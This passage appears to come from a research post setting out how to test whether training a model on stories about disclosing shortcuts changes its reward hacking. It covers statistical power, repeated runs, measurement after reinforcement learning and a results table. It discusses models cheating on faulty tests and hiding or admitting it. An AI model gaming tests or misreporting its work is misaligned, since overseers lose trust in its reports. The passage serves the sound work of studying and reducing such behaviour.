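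The remedy is to give every copy the same shortcuts to report. Before training on any stories, the developer runs the original model on many tasks and saves the transcripts in which it takes a shortcut, cutting each one off just before the final report. Each trained copy then receives these transcripts as if they were its own work and writes the report. Because the shortcuts are identical, a difference between the copies' reports reflects how readily they disclose shortcuts. The developer also includes an equal number of transcripts without shortcuts, to measure how often each copy confesses falsely.

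This measure is artificial because a copy may not treat the transcript as its own work. It might then disown the shortcut too readily, as Chaurasia and colleagues' models did with other people's errors. Using transcripts from the original model should help, because all the copies come from it. But transcripts can't replace tasks on which each copy acts freely, because only those tasks show how often it takes shortcuts.

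### How many tasks and training runs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in the shortcut rate from 10% to 13%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real rise of that size four times in five, and 5% significance, meaning that it would report a difference one time in 20 if there were none. The number of tasks needed for each training set is then approximately

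n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. With 0.10 and 0.13, this gives about 1,770 tasks per set, or 10,620 for all six.

At a shortcut rate of 10%, 1,770 tasks yield about 177 shortcuts. That is just enough to detect a rise in the disclosure rate from 40% to 55%, which takes about 170 shortcuts. Detecting a smaller change would require more tasks, or more of the fixed transcripts, which need much less compute to run.

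These figures are for one comparison. A developer making five comparisons could require 1% significance for each, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% but raises the number of tasks to about 2,640 per set.

A base rate of 10% is plausible for some models but not for others. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. If the model starts at 2%, detecting the same proportional rise, to 2.6%, takes about 9,800 tasks per set. In *ALEval*, one of the six models took only two shortcuts and another took only four, far too few to estimate a disclosure rate. Raising the base rate with harder tasks or a looser prompt would take less work than running thousands more tasks.

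ImpossibleBench has 452 tasks in each of its two versions, so the developer would have to run each task about twice in each version. Repeated attempts are less informative than new tasks, because a model may cheat on the same few problems every time. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine problems with faulty tests and found hacking rates on individual problems ranging from 2.5% to 77.5%. She accounts for differences between problems and between models in her statistical analysis, but still warns that nine problems are too few to generalize from with confidence. Giving every copy the same problems at least prevents a difference in difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of the stories.

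#### Several runs of each set

Adding more tasks can't make up for having only one training run per set. Jose and Stastny, and separately Feng and colleagues, found that runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models. With a single run on each set, nobody could tell whether a 15-point rise in disclosure came from the stories or from chance.

The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. If the shortcut rates of identically trained models have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 16 runs per set (2 × 7.85), however many tasks each model attempts. With a standard deviation of 1 point, two runs might be enough in theory, but they are too few to show that the variation is that small. *HACKTRACE* used seven pairs of runs in one experiment and found a difference of 4.7 points in honest solutions, with an uncertainty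 range of −1.9 to 11.4.

A sensible start is four or five runs each of the neutral and disclosed sets, which the developer can use to estimate the variation before deciding whether it can afford the full experiment. The full experiment is probably too expensive for a large model, so the developer will have to use a smaller related model, whose results may not carry over.

### When to measure

The developer should measure both rates after training on the stories, after post-training, and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can exploit.

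The early measurement shows what the stories taught before other training affects the model. A model that has only just finished midtraining may not be capable enough for long coding tasks, in which case the fixed transcripts will be more useful. The measurement after post-training shows what behavior users would see if later training never rewarded a shortcut.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small tendency into a large one, as it did in the models Khalifa and colleagues trained. Even ordinary reinforcement learning seems to increase shortcuts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after such training, and the later model in each pair took 32% to 170% more shortcuts. The increase was much larger on coding tasks than on other tasks.

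The developer should deliberately include some faulty tests in the reinforcement learning, using different tasks from those in the evaluation. Measuring cheating every few training steps also helps, because copies that all end up cheating may have learned to do so at different speeds.

At each point, some of the tasks should resemble the stories, with a stubborn bug and a release due at six, because an effect may not show on easy tasks. But pressure alone can increase cheating. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the rate was 68% without pressure and 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. The comparison should therefore be with the copy trained on neutral stories, under the same pressure.

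### Acting on the results

The changes in this table are relative to the copies that read neutral stories.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rises, shortcuts don't | The model learned the confession without the shortcut | Use the stories, if this still holds after reinforcement learning |
| Both rates rise | The model learned Wren's whole routine, or added shortcuts that are easy to admit | Check the fixed transcripts. If disclosure rose there too, apply the break-even formula with the *k* chosen beforehand. Otherwise, use fewer stories with completed shortcuts |
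| Only shortcuts rise | The model learned the shortcut and ignored the confession | Don't use the stories. Try stories about declining, and teach disclosure with rewards |
| False confessions rise | The model learned to confess regardless of what it did | Add stories in which an agent does honest work and reports it plainly, then test again |
| The effect vanishes after post-training | Later training overrode the stories, or the early result was chance | Repeat with new runs. If only the disclosure vanished, drop the stories or add examples of disclosure to post-training |
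| Shortcuts return after reinforcement learning or under pressure | The tendency survived where the easier tests didn't reveal it | Don't use the stories in this form. Remove completed shortcuts from them, fix the faulty training tests, and repeat the whole test |
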